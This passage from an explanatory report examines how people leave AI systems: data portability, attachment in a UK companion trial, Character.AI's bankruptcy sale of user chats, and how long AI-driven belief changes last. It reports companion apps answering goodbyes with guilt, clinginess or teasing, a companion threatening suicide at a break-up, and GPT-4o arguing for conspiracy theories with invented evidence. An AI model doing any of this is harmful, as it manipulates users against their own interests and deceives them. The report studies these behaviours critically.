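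She can also check whether an import changes the advice she gets. Before the import, she asks the new assistant about the flu vaccine several times, each time in a new chat with memory off so that her questions don't start a new profile. She then imports the summary, turns memory on and asks the same question again. If the answers consistently become more doubtful, the imported profile is the likely cause, because the model and the question are the same. Comparing the old assistant with the new one would be less informative, since their models differ. Gemini users can also read and change a summary of what it remembers, as Davies (2026) reported in November in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*.

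### Does portability give people exit?

Portability makes leaving easier, but it does not make the old company stop using the data, because an export only creates a copy. If Nora imports her chats into Gemini and does nothing else, both companies will have them. After checking that the export has arrived and opens properly, she must still delete her old chats and memory or close the account.

Portability can benefit people who never leave. A company that knows its users can easily move has more reason to take their complaints seriously, as Hirschman argued about believable threats to leave. The Data Transfer Initiative argues that portability would make companies compete on quality and give them stronger incentives to make their products safe.

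The effect of letting users take their profiles to another provider depends on what they regard as quality. Someone who wants accurate answers could move to a more accurate assistant without losing years of notes, but someone who enjoys agreement could just as easily move to an assistant that agrees with them more, and that assistant would be able to find their views in the profile.

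## Leaving a system one is attached to

People who are attached to an AI system can be reluctant to leave it even when deleting the app is easy, and some apps are designed to discourage them from leaving. Copying their notes to a new assistant does little for them. Sometimes the provider makes the decision for them by changing or closing a service they wanted to keep using.

### Attachment in a four-week trial

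*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. The researchers then tested whether a model's manner can make people attached to it. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, by steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences, while the most relationship-avoiding one was cold and formal.

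Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the model could use summaries of their earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

Every Friday, people in the longer trial rated from 0 to 100 how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. This rise came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

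In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because participants had tired of the warmer versions and partly because they had grown to like the colder ones. They also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warmer versions.

These are averages, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at parting rose or fell:

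| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23% who liked the model less but were sadder to part from it as showing signals of dependency. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fell into this group. Comparing warm versions discussing personal matters with cold versions discussing politics, it was one more for every 11. But the grouping uses only the direction of change, so someone who became slightly sadder counts the same as someone who became much sadder. In the largest group, attachment and enjoyment grew together, as they might in a friendship.

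A difference of six points out of 100 is modest, and it is between a warm model and a cold one, not between AI use and no use. Some of the sadness in the last week may also have been about the end of a paid study that 93% of participants said they enjoyed. That would have affected users of every version, so it doesn't explain the difference between versions.

### Saying goodbye to a model

People may report feelings they would not act on, so at the end of both trials Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took some of the participants' own time.

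In the month-long trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. Their average sadness score was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who did not. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

People were most likely to say goodbye to moderately relationship-seeking versions. But many also said goodbye to the coldest version, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall. After parting from the coldest version, 15.8% of people felt more negative towards it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others.

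A goodbye is weak evidence that someone would have trouble leaving. It may express politeness or a wish for a proper ending, and nobody in the trial could choose to stay. The trial shows that many people treat the end of a month's conversations as a parting, but it did not measure how many would have delayed leaving if they could.

### Does a shared history hold people?

Giving the model access to past chats mostly made no detectable difference in the trial, although a long shared history seems an obvious reason to stay with a companion. Participants clearly noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those with memory gave an average of 83.6 out of 100, and those without it gave 33.0. But memory did not make the model more likeable or engaging, and it moved people only 3 points along a scale from "tool" to "friend", compared with 14 points for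 a relationship-seeking manner. Even without memory, the warmer versions seemed to participants to remember more.

Companion users often credit memory with a larger effect. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One said that when her companion mentioned a small detail from days earlier, she felt that he genuinely remembered her. The interviews describe what people noticed but, unlike the trial, don't measure what difference memory made. But the trial involved only a month of short, assigned conversations, and two years of evening talks might create a stronger attachment.

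*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who leave one companion chatbot could soon see another in much the same way. In the study, 110 companion users talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their perceptions of it began to resemble their perceptions of their own companions. None of them had to give up their companion to take part, so the study provides little evidence about grief.

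People who leave an AI companion may also want another one. In the UK trials, a month with a relationship-seeking model raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points, relative to a relationship-avoiding one. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. Someone can therefore leave a provider for good and still want AI companionship more than they otherwise would. This is a form of personal residue, the influence that remains in the user after exit.

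### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps usually earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers have a reason to keep people talking. Users often say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to respond before they go. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chatbot data, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

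To see how apps respond when users say goodbye, researchers staged 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none.

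An experiment with 1,161 adults then tested whether such replies keep people from leaving. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, received one of six replies and could leave or continue. In another experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
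|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |

People stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment when they were promised "one more thing", and some answered the more forceful replies out of anger. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 conversations in which people kept writing. In three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and many wrote back out of politeness to the software.

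The teasing message was the most effective reply and also one of the least likely to make people want to quit. Companies that lose customers over clingy messages have a reason to drop them, but teasing does not seem to drive customers away as much. Competition may therefore remove the crudest tactics without discouraging teasing.

These experiments concern ending a conversation rather than a relationship. An extra minute and a half is a small delay, and the experiment did not test whether repeated delays make people less likely to delete an app. The audit dates from 2025, and the apps may have changed since. No direct replication appears to have been published, although related work finds similar designs. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reviewed five popular companion apps and found substantial dark patterns, meaning designs that steer users against their own interests. *EUDAIMONIA*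 (2026) provides a rubric that can also be used to check general assistants for appeals to guilt, cliffhangers and unrequested invitations to return.

### Breaking up with a companion

Chen and Hiniker's interviews come closer to real exits. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything", including whether to delete the app. When she logged in again several years later for the study, the provider still had her chat history, and the companion greeted her as though it had been waiting.

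One woman tried to break up with a possessive companion on Character.AI, and it replied by threatening suicide. She knew it was not a person, but she was frightened enough to avoid AI relationships afterwards. Another user had based the character on a figure from a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than a deliberate attempt to retain her. The effect on someone trying to leave is much the same either way, and the provider can still prevent its characters from responding to a break-up like this.

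Six of the 16 participants had ended their relationships, so leaving is possible. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted publicly about their companions, which probably produced more dramatic stories than a random sample would have.

### When the provider ends it

A provider can take away what users are attached to without closing their accounts. In February 2023, Replika abruptly stopped its companions from doing erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions resembling grief. A month later, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

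OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed the model again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

In both cases, users kept their accounts and could still save or delete their old conversations. But an export could not preserve the companion's manner. That comes largely from the model's weights and the provider's instructions, which are not part of a user's data. If manner creates more attachment than memory does, as the UK trials suggest, the right to take one's chats elsewhere protects the less important source of attachment. Advance notice matters more, because it gives people time to say goodbye, save what they want and try a replacement before the old model disappears.

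### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's bankruptcy raised a different problem because the provider planned to transfer its users' records to a new owner. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announced on October 12 that the company had entered bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. The service would stay up during the search but close if no suitable buyer appeared. Within days, Begeek's *Character.AI au bord du gouffre* (2026) urged users to save their data.

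The chats are unusually sensitive. State attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Some users had reason to believe nobody else would read what they wrote. When two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it said everything would stay "just between you and me", according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

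The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), posted on November 5, gave users until November 18 to file a written objection with a court in Delaware. They had to state the specific basis for the objection and send copies to several sets of lawyers, which few people who had confided in a chatbot were likely to manage in 13 days.

During Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, a federal bankruptcy official, 39 states and Washington, D.C. objected on users' behalf and asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company said its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, and that the judge encouraged an appointment but did not require one. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft contract then left out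 all nine conditions the states wanted for user data. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, arguing that the company had promised never to sell users' data, according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

The signed November 16 sale contract named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company registered three days earlier, as the buyer. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the contract required a court order that would let the chats move without anyone's further consent and protect the buyer from claims over earlier conversations. Character.AI's privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed, and the contract did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after that.

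Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer and says the data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The company will not transfer the accounts and data of under-18s, but the announcement does not mention whether they will be deleted. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8 and could still attach conditions. The company expects to complete the sale around December 31.

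Attached users value continuity, and in that respect the sale is better for them than a closure would have been. But the buyer will receive both the chat histories and the models that use them, which is everything it needs to keep influencing the same people. The announcement offers adults no way to keep their companion while withholding their past chats from the new owner. Someone who doesn't trust the buyer would have to save a copy, delete the account before the sale closes and give up the companion.

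### Attachment as something users choose

Many people want to be attached to an AI companion, and missing it afterwards does not prove that it harmed them. People also grieve for friends and pets, and few would prefer to have cared less. One autistic user told Chen and Hiniker that talking to a companion that seemed to share his experience helped his mental health and was worth $40. De Freitas and others found in earlier work that companions can reduce loneliness.

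In the UK trials, relationship-seeking models improved people's mood slightly after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month, and the models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The participants were ordinary adults assigned to a model, so the results do not rule out a benefit for lonely people who seek out a companion and choose one that suits them.

Colburn's test for covert influence helps separate a chosen attachment from a manipulated one. Another participant in the interviews said that he and his companion both "knew" she was virtual, yet her messages still moved him deeply, so his attachment survives knowing what she is. By contrast, a user who knew that the promise of "one more thing" was only a way to delay them would have much less reason to stay.

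A user can benefit from an AI companion and still have trouble leaving it, so enjoyment doesn't show that he could leave. The user who valued his $40 companion also tried to leave Kindroid, one of the apps he used, but went back because the moving faces and gestures seemed so lifelike. His return doesn't show that the benefit was false.

Providers can make companions easier to leave while keeping them useful. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers, recommends letting conversations end naturally, giving users control over what the system remembers, and not implying that the AI has needs they must meet. Flourish does not use manipulative farewells, which suggests that at least the first recommendation is practical.

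Reducing attachment itself would be a harder choice for providers, because a colder companion would probably lose some of its appeal to new users. In the UK trials, moderately relationship-seeking models were both the most engaging and the most likely to create attachment, and typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level. However, people in the trials came to like the colder versions more over time.

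## Whether beliefs return after use stops

Deleting a companion app or resetting a feed does not immediately change a person's beliefs. Those beliefs may later drift back towards what the person used to think, as Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model assumes, or stay where the system moved them. Researchers have mainly studied this by switching people's feed algorithms on or off for several weeks, or by contacting people again weeks or months after an AI system tried to persuade them.

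### Seven weeks with X's algorithm on or off

In 2023, X let users choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users, asked which feed each person already used, randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

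Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, X's default. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one in which some people turned the algorithm on and another in which some turned it off. The table shows the differences between people who switched feeds and those who didn't, in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers vary.

| | Turning the algorithm on | Turning the algorithm off |
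|---|---|---|
| People who switched | 580 | 1,841 |
| People who kept their feed | 626 | 1,918 |
| Effect on political attitudes | 0.12 SD more conservative | 0.02 SD, not significant |
| Effect on engagement with X | 0.14 SD higher | 0.06 SD lower, not significant |
| Effect on partisanship and polarization | None detected | None detected |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. The effect was easier to see on single questions. People who turned the algorithm on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. They did not change which party they identified with, or how much more warmly they felt about their own party than the other.

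Turning the algorithm off did not move attitudes back. This comparison had about three times as many people as the one that tested turning it on, so a small sample does not explain the result. Its reported P value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.04 standard deviations either way, which means it would have detected a reversal as large as the original shift.

### The accounts people keep following

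Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many from news organizations. People who turned it on then began following more of the accounts it showed them. By the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

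This also changed what their chronological feeds contained. A browser extension recorded both feeds for a smaller group of participants. The chronological feeds of people assigned to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people assigned to stay off it. People assigned to the algorithm who later turned it off would still see posts from accounts it had introduced them to. People who turned the algorithm off during the experiment did not significantly change the accounts they followed.

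Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers infer that its effects last because turning it on changed one group's attitudes, while turning it off did not change another group's. The groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and those who chose the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college education and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, someone who wants more control over what they see might both avoid the algorithm and react to it differently.

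At least three explanations fit the results. The algorithm may have changed long-time users' attitudes, and the accounts they now follow may sustain the change. It may have changed their attitudes in a way that no longer needs support from the feed. Or it may never have affected them much, so there was little to reverse. Unfollowing accounts would help only in the first case. Seven weeks may also be too short for an attitude formed over several years to fade.

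The findings also come from one platform at one time. X has rebuilt its algorithm since 2023, and the change in attitudes came mostly from Republicans and independents. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might produce no average shift, even if it changed many individuals' views.

### Changing the feed and leaving the platform

In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but here too, turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarization.

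Meta's algorithms may have had little political influence. The results from X suggest another explanation, that the algorithms had already influenced users, who kept following the accounts they had found through them. The Meta experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it only tested switching the algorithm off.

Established users can probably still be influenced. In another experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in the algorithmic feed. This affected how participants felt about their political opponents.

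Leaving a platform seems to affect political attitudes more than changing its settings does. Gauthier and colleagues cite a trial in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. In another, deactivation during the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivation, unlike a change of feed, cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

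That explanation is plausible, but people who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends and access to news there, and they gain free time. Any of these changes could affect their politics. Becoming less polarized is different from returning to an earlier view, and a trial that starts after people have used Facebook for years cannot show what they would think if they had never joined.

### How long one AI conversation lasts

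Follow-up surveys after conversations with an AI system test more directly whether a belief lasts without further support from the system, because these conversations do not leave users with a list of accounts that keep posting. The survey results vary widely.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choosing by about 20% on average, and that the effect was no smaller two months later.

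Effects on political opinions fade faster. In one experiment from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed a political issue with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them. Conversations across the whole study averaged nine minutes. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking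 to the pro-Harris one.

For each point that participants moved immediately after the conversation, about a third of a point remained more than a month later. The figure would be a quarter if everyone who missed the follow-up had fully reverted. Both estimates compare two changes in the same person, so random assignment does not protect them from bias. When Lin and colleagues compared the randomly assigned groups, about 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

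Changes in moral judgments seemed to last better in a small experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 53 people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate the immorality of acts such as promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to make each person's judgment stricter or more lenient, and 47 people returned two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating on a nine-point scale fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. The difference between 7.0 and 6.8 was not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening.

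The design also makes the size of the effect hard to judge. The chatbot argued towards the middle of the scale, for leniency when a rating was above it and for strictness when a rating was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the cause. Their comparison with neutral conversations is less reassuring because it averaged high and low ratings together, so opposite movements would have cancelled out.

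A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), followed people for longer. A GPT-3.5 chatbot argued about legal kidney markets and free trade, using four kinds of argument. Most of the changes in attitude lasted a week, but after seven weeks only arguments told as stories still had a detectable effect. When the four kinds were combined, the thesis found an overall change that persisted after 18 weeks. Combining them makes a small effect easier to detect, so this does not mean that the other arguments had become effective again. The four kinds also did not differ reliably in how well they persuaded people, so the seven-week result is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer.

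The thesis also found that people who vividly remembered the conversation had changed their attitudes more, but accurately remembering the argument made no difference. If that holds generally, people may keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it, which would make the opinion harder to reconsider.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI models or human persuaders argued for one of ten British policies in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. In September 2026, five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

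| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | All of it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | British politics | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | Over a month | A quarter to a third |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | All of it |
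| *Durable attitude change using active processing* | Kidney markets, free trade | 18 weeks | A detectable part |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

The difference may arise because people soon hear opposing arguments about a contested policy, while later evidence usually supports someone who has given up a false conspiracy theory. But results for conspiracy beliefs are also mixed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that conversations in the days after the 2024 attempt to kill Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk reduced belief in conspiracy theories about those events. One to two months later, participants were also less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories, but only in some of the analyses.

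### Fading that slows down

A simple model of fading is that the same proportion disappears every month. If half an effect remains after one month, the share left after t months is

share left = 0.5ᵗ

If a system's influence on a person's beliefs halves every month after they stop using it, a quarter remains after two months, 1.6% after six and 0.1% after ten. The person would be almost free of its influence within half a year.

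The long follow-up does not fit this pattern. If an effect faded by the same proportion each month and 14% remained after ten months, about 82% would have remained after the first month, roughly twice what the one-month studies of political opinions found. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 39% remained after one month. At that rate, less than 0.01% would remain after ten months.

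A better description is that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. Let s be the lasting part and r the share of the rest that survives each month:

share left = s + (1 − s) × rᵗ

With s = 0.14 and r = 0.29, 39% of the original effect remains after one month, 21% after two and just over 14% after six. These values only illustrate the shape of the curve, because they combine two experiments with different models and instructions. The lasting part, estimated at 1.9 points, is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect. The researchers had not planned the follow-up when they registered the study, and the lasting part may be fading slowly.

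An average of 14% could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of the change in belief, or that one person in seven kept all of it. The second would matter much more for those people, though the average would look just as harmless.

Effects on behaviour may disappear even when some of the change in opinion remains. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model ask people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. This raised the share of the bonus donated at the time by 21 percentage points. When the researchers gave people a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave.

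### From one conversation to months of use

Most of these experiments tested a single conversation on each subject, while people may discuss the same subject with an assistant for years. Suppose that one conversation a month moves someone 10 points towards a view, that half of each effect is left after a month, and that effects simply add. Just after the nth conversation, the total is

total = 10 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5ⁿ⁻¹)

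This gives a total of 10 points after the first conversation, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third. The total approaches 20, twice the effect of one conversation, because at that level the 10 points lost each month equal the 10 points gained. If the conversations then stop, the total falls to 10 points after a month and 0.3 after six.

The result is very different if part of each effect lasts. If 14% of every 10-point effect never fades, each conversation leaves a lasting 1.4 points, and a year of monthly conversations leaves almost 17. Six months after a single conversation, the two models predict effects of 0.2 and 1.4 points, which would be hard to tell apart. Six months after a year of monthly use, they predict 0.3 and 17. A small lasting effect in a one-session experiment could therefore add up to a large one for a long-term user.

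The combined effect of repeated exposures is probably smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports an experiment in which 318 people received three rounds of biased answers. The measured shift in their voting preferences towards the candidate those answers favoured was 72.1% after the first round, 91.2% after the second and 98.6% after the third, so each round added less than the one before. An assistant that repeats arguments a user has already heard might likewise have less and less effect.

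The experiments may also exaggerate everyday influence because the researchers told the models to persuade, which ordinary assistants are usually not told to do. On the other hand, people can talk to an assistant every day, and its memory can revive a fading opinion. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a rare attempt to record repeated conversations, with 770 Italian participants each discussing one subject, such as climate change, with an AI model in four weekly sessions. Four weeks is still much shorter than the periods of use that worry people most.

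Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to know whether someone has stopped using AI. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) studied patients who could consult a health chatbot through a link that expired after their medical visit. Three to six months later, they went to the doctor as often as other patients, but they still differed in the tests they received. One consultation with the chatbot may have changed what they asked doctors for. They may equally have kept using other AI tools, in which case the influence never stopped.

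People can also keep habits of judgment they formed with an AI system's help after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 study, people sorted images in an invented medical task with advice from a supposed AI system that made systematic errors. When they later did the task without the advice, they kept making the same errors. They were new to the task and had nothing else to rely on, so experienced doctors might be less affected.

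### Does telling people help?

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people discount what a system tells them when they know it is slanted. In the study, 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues while an AI tool, which the researchers had set to favour one side, suggested how to continue their sentences. For example, when a participant began with "In my view", the tool might propose that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Constitution.

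People who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who accepted none of the suggested text also moved closer to that position. About three quarters of people who received suggestions found them reasonable and balanced.

Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes two experiments. In one, the researchers warned some people about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinions.

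How the tool influences people may explain part of this. In the other experiment, some participants read a list of similar arguments instead of receiving suggestions as they typed, and their opinions moved less. Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest that people adopt a view partly because they have written it themselves. Learning that the tool was biased does not remove the reasons they have just put into words. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before using AI, so he knows the starting idea was his. The experiments did not test whether this works.

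Telling people that an AI system will try to persuade them also makes little difference when it argues with evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Among participants who were told that it would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points. That was an estimated 1.8 points less than in the standard version. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the true difference could also be about six points. The model was clearly less persuasive when it had to argue without facts. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants in the election experiment by Lin and colleagues also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

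Warnings can work if they give people a reason to distrust the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had been told it was biased against their political side. But ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among academic economists, against misconceptions that participants held, so the warning helped preserve mistaken beliefs. A general warning lowers trust in everything a system tells users, true or false, and does not help them work out which beliefs to drop.

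### Corrections that work

Answering the specific claims seems to work much better. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued that the theory was true, and belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted each false claim from the first. Belief fell by 19.2 points, which left it 5.8 points lower than at the start.

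The same happened with the ordinary version of GPT-4o. One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

Unlike the failed warnings, this correction dealt with particular claims, took the form of a conversation, and concerned theories that were nearly all false. The death penalty, by contrast, is partly a question of values, so no fact-check can settle what someone should think about it. No experiment here compares the two approaches on the same subject, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

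Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the correction, so they do not show how long its effect lasts. The correction is itself a persuasive conversation, and its effect may fade as other persuasion does. If it faded faster than the effect of the original argument, some of the false belief could return. The correction also did more than undo the first conversation, because participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. That is welcome when the theory is false, but the same method could push someone too far on a question where the evidence is mixed.

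A correction also depends on someone knowing what the first system told the user. The researchers had a transcript and could check its claims, but few users could do this unaided. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People may also not look for a correction, since being misled increased participants' trust in AI more than hearing accurate arguments against the theory did.

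A user who has saved old conversations could ask a different assistant that has no memory of them to check their main claims. This would resemble the second conversation in the experiment, except that the user would first have to suspect a problem, and the new assistant might make the same errors as the old one.

Another approach is to make people more willing to question their views in general. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation with an AI system moderately increased participants' intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. The increase was just as large two weeks later. This could help someone whose opinions came from many small influences that nobody can list, though people who feel more open to being wrong may still not find their errors.

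Corrections are weakest when a system has misled someone without stating anything false. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by about 4.6 points, partly by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A fact-checker would find little to rebut in such a conversation, and the same may be true of Ines's conversations about housing.

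## Letting users set their own personalization

Users who can read and change what a system infers about them, and limit what it keeps, can correct a mistaken inference before it affects months of answers. Suppose Ines suspects that an assistant has slanted her views on housing. Two years of conversations may already have shaped those views, and no one can find and correct every small influence. She might have less to undo if she had controlled her profile from the start.

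Such control protects people only against influence that depends on the profile. A chatbot that knows nothing about a user can still mislead them.

### A field study with 22 people

In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) tested how people use such controls. For 53 days, 22 participants in six countries received film recommendations from a catalogue of 8,807 titles. The system used federated learning, in which each person's device trains a model on their viewing history, keeps that history on the device, and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a server. The server averages everyone's changes into a shared model and sends it back to the devices.

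Participants could switch between a standard ranking, based on their own tastes, and a diversity-enhanced one, in which 60% of the titles came from varied genres. They could also choose a local-only mode, which stopped their device from contributing to the shared model. When someone leaves such a system, the company has no viewing history on its servers to delete, but the person's past contributions remain mixed into the shared model.

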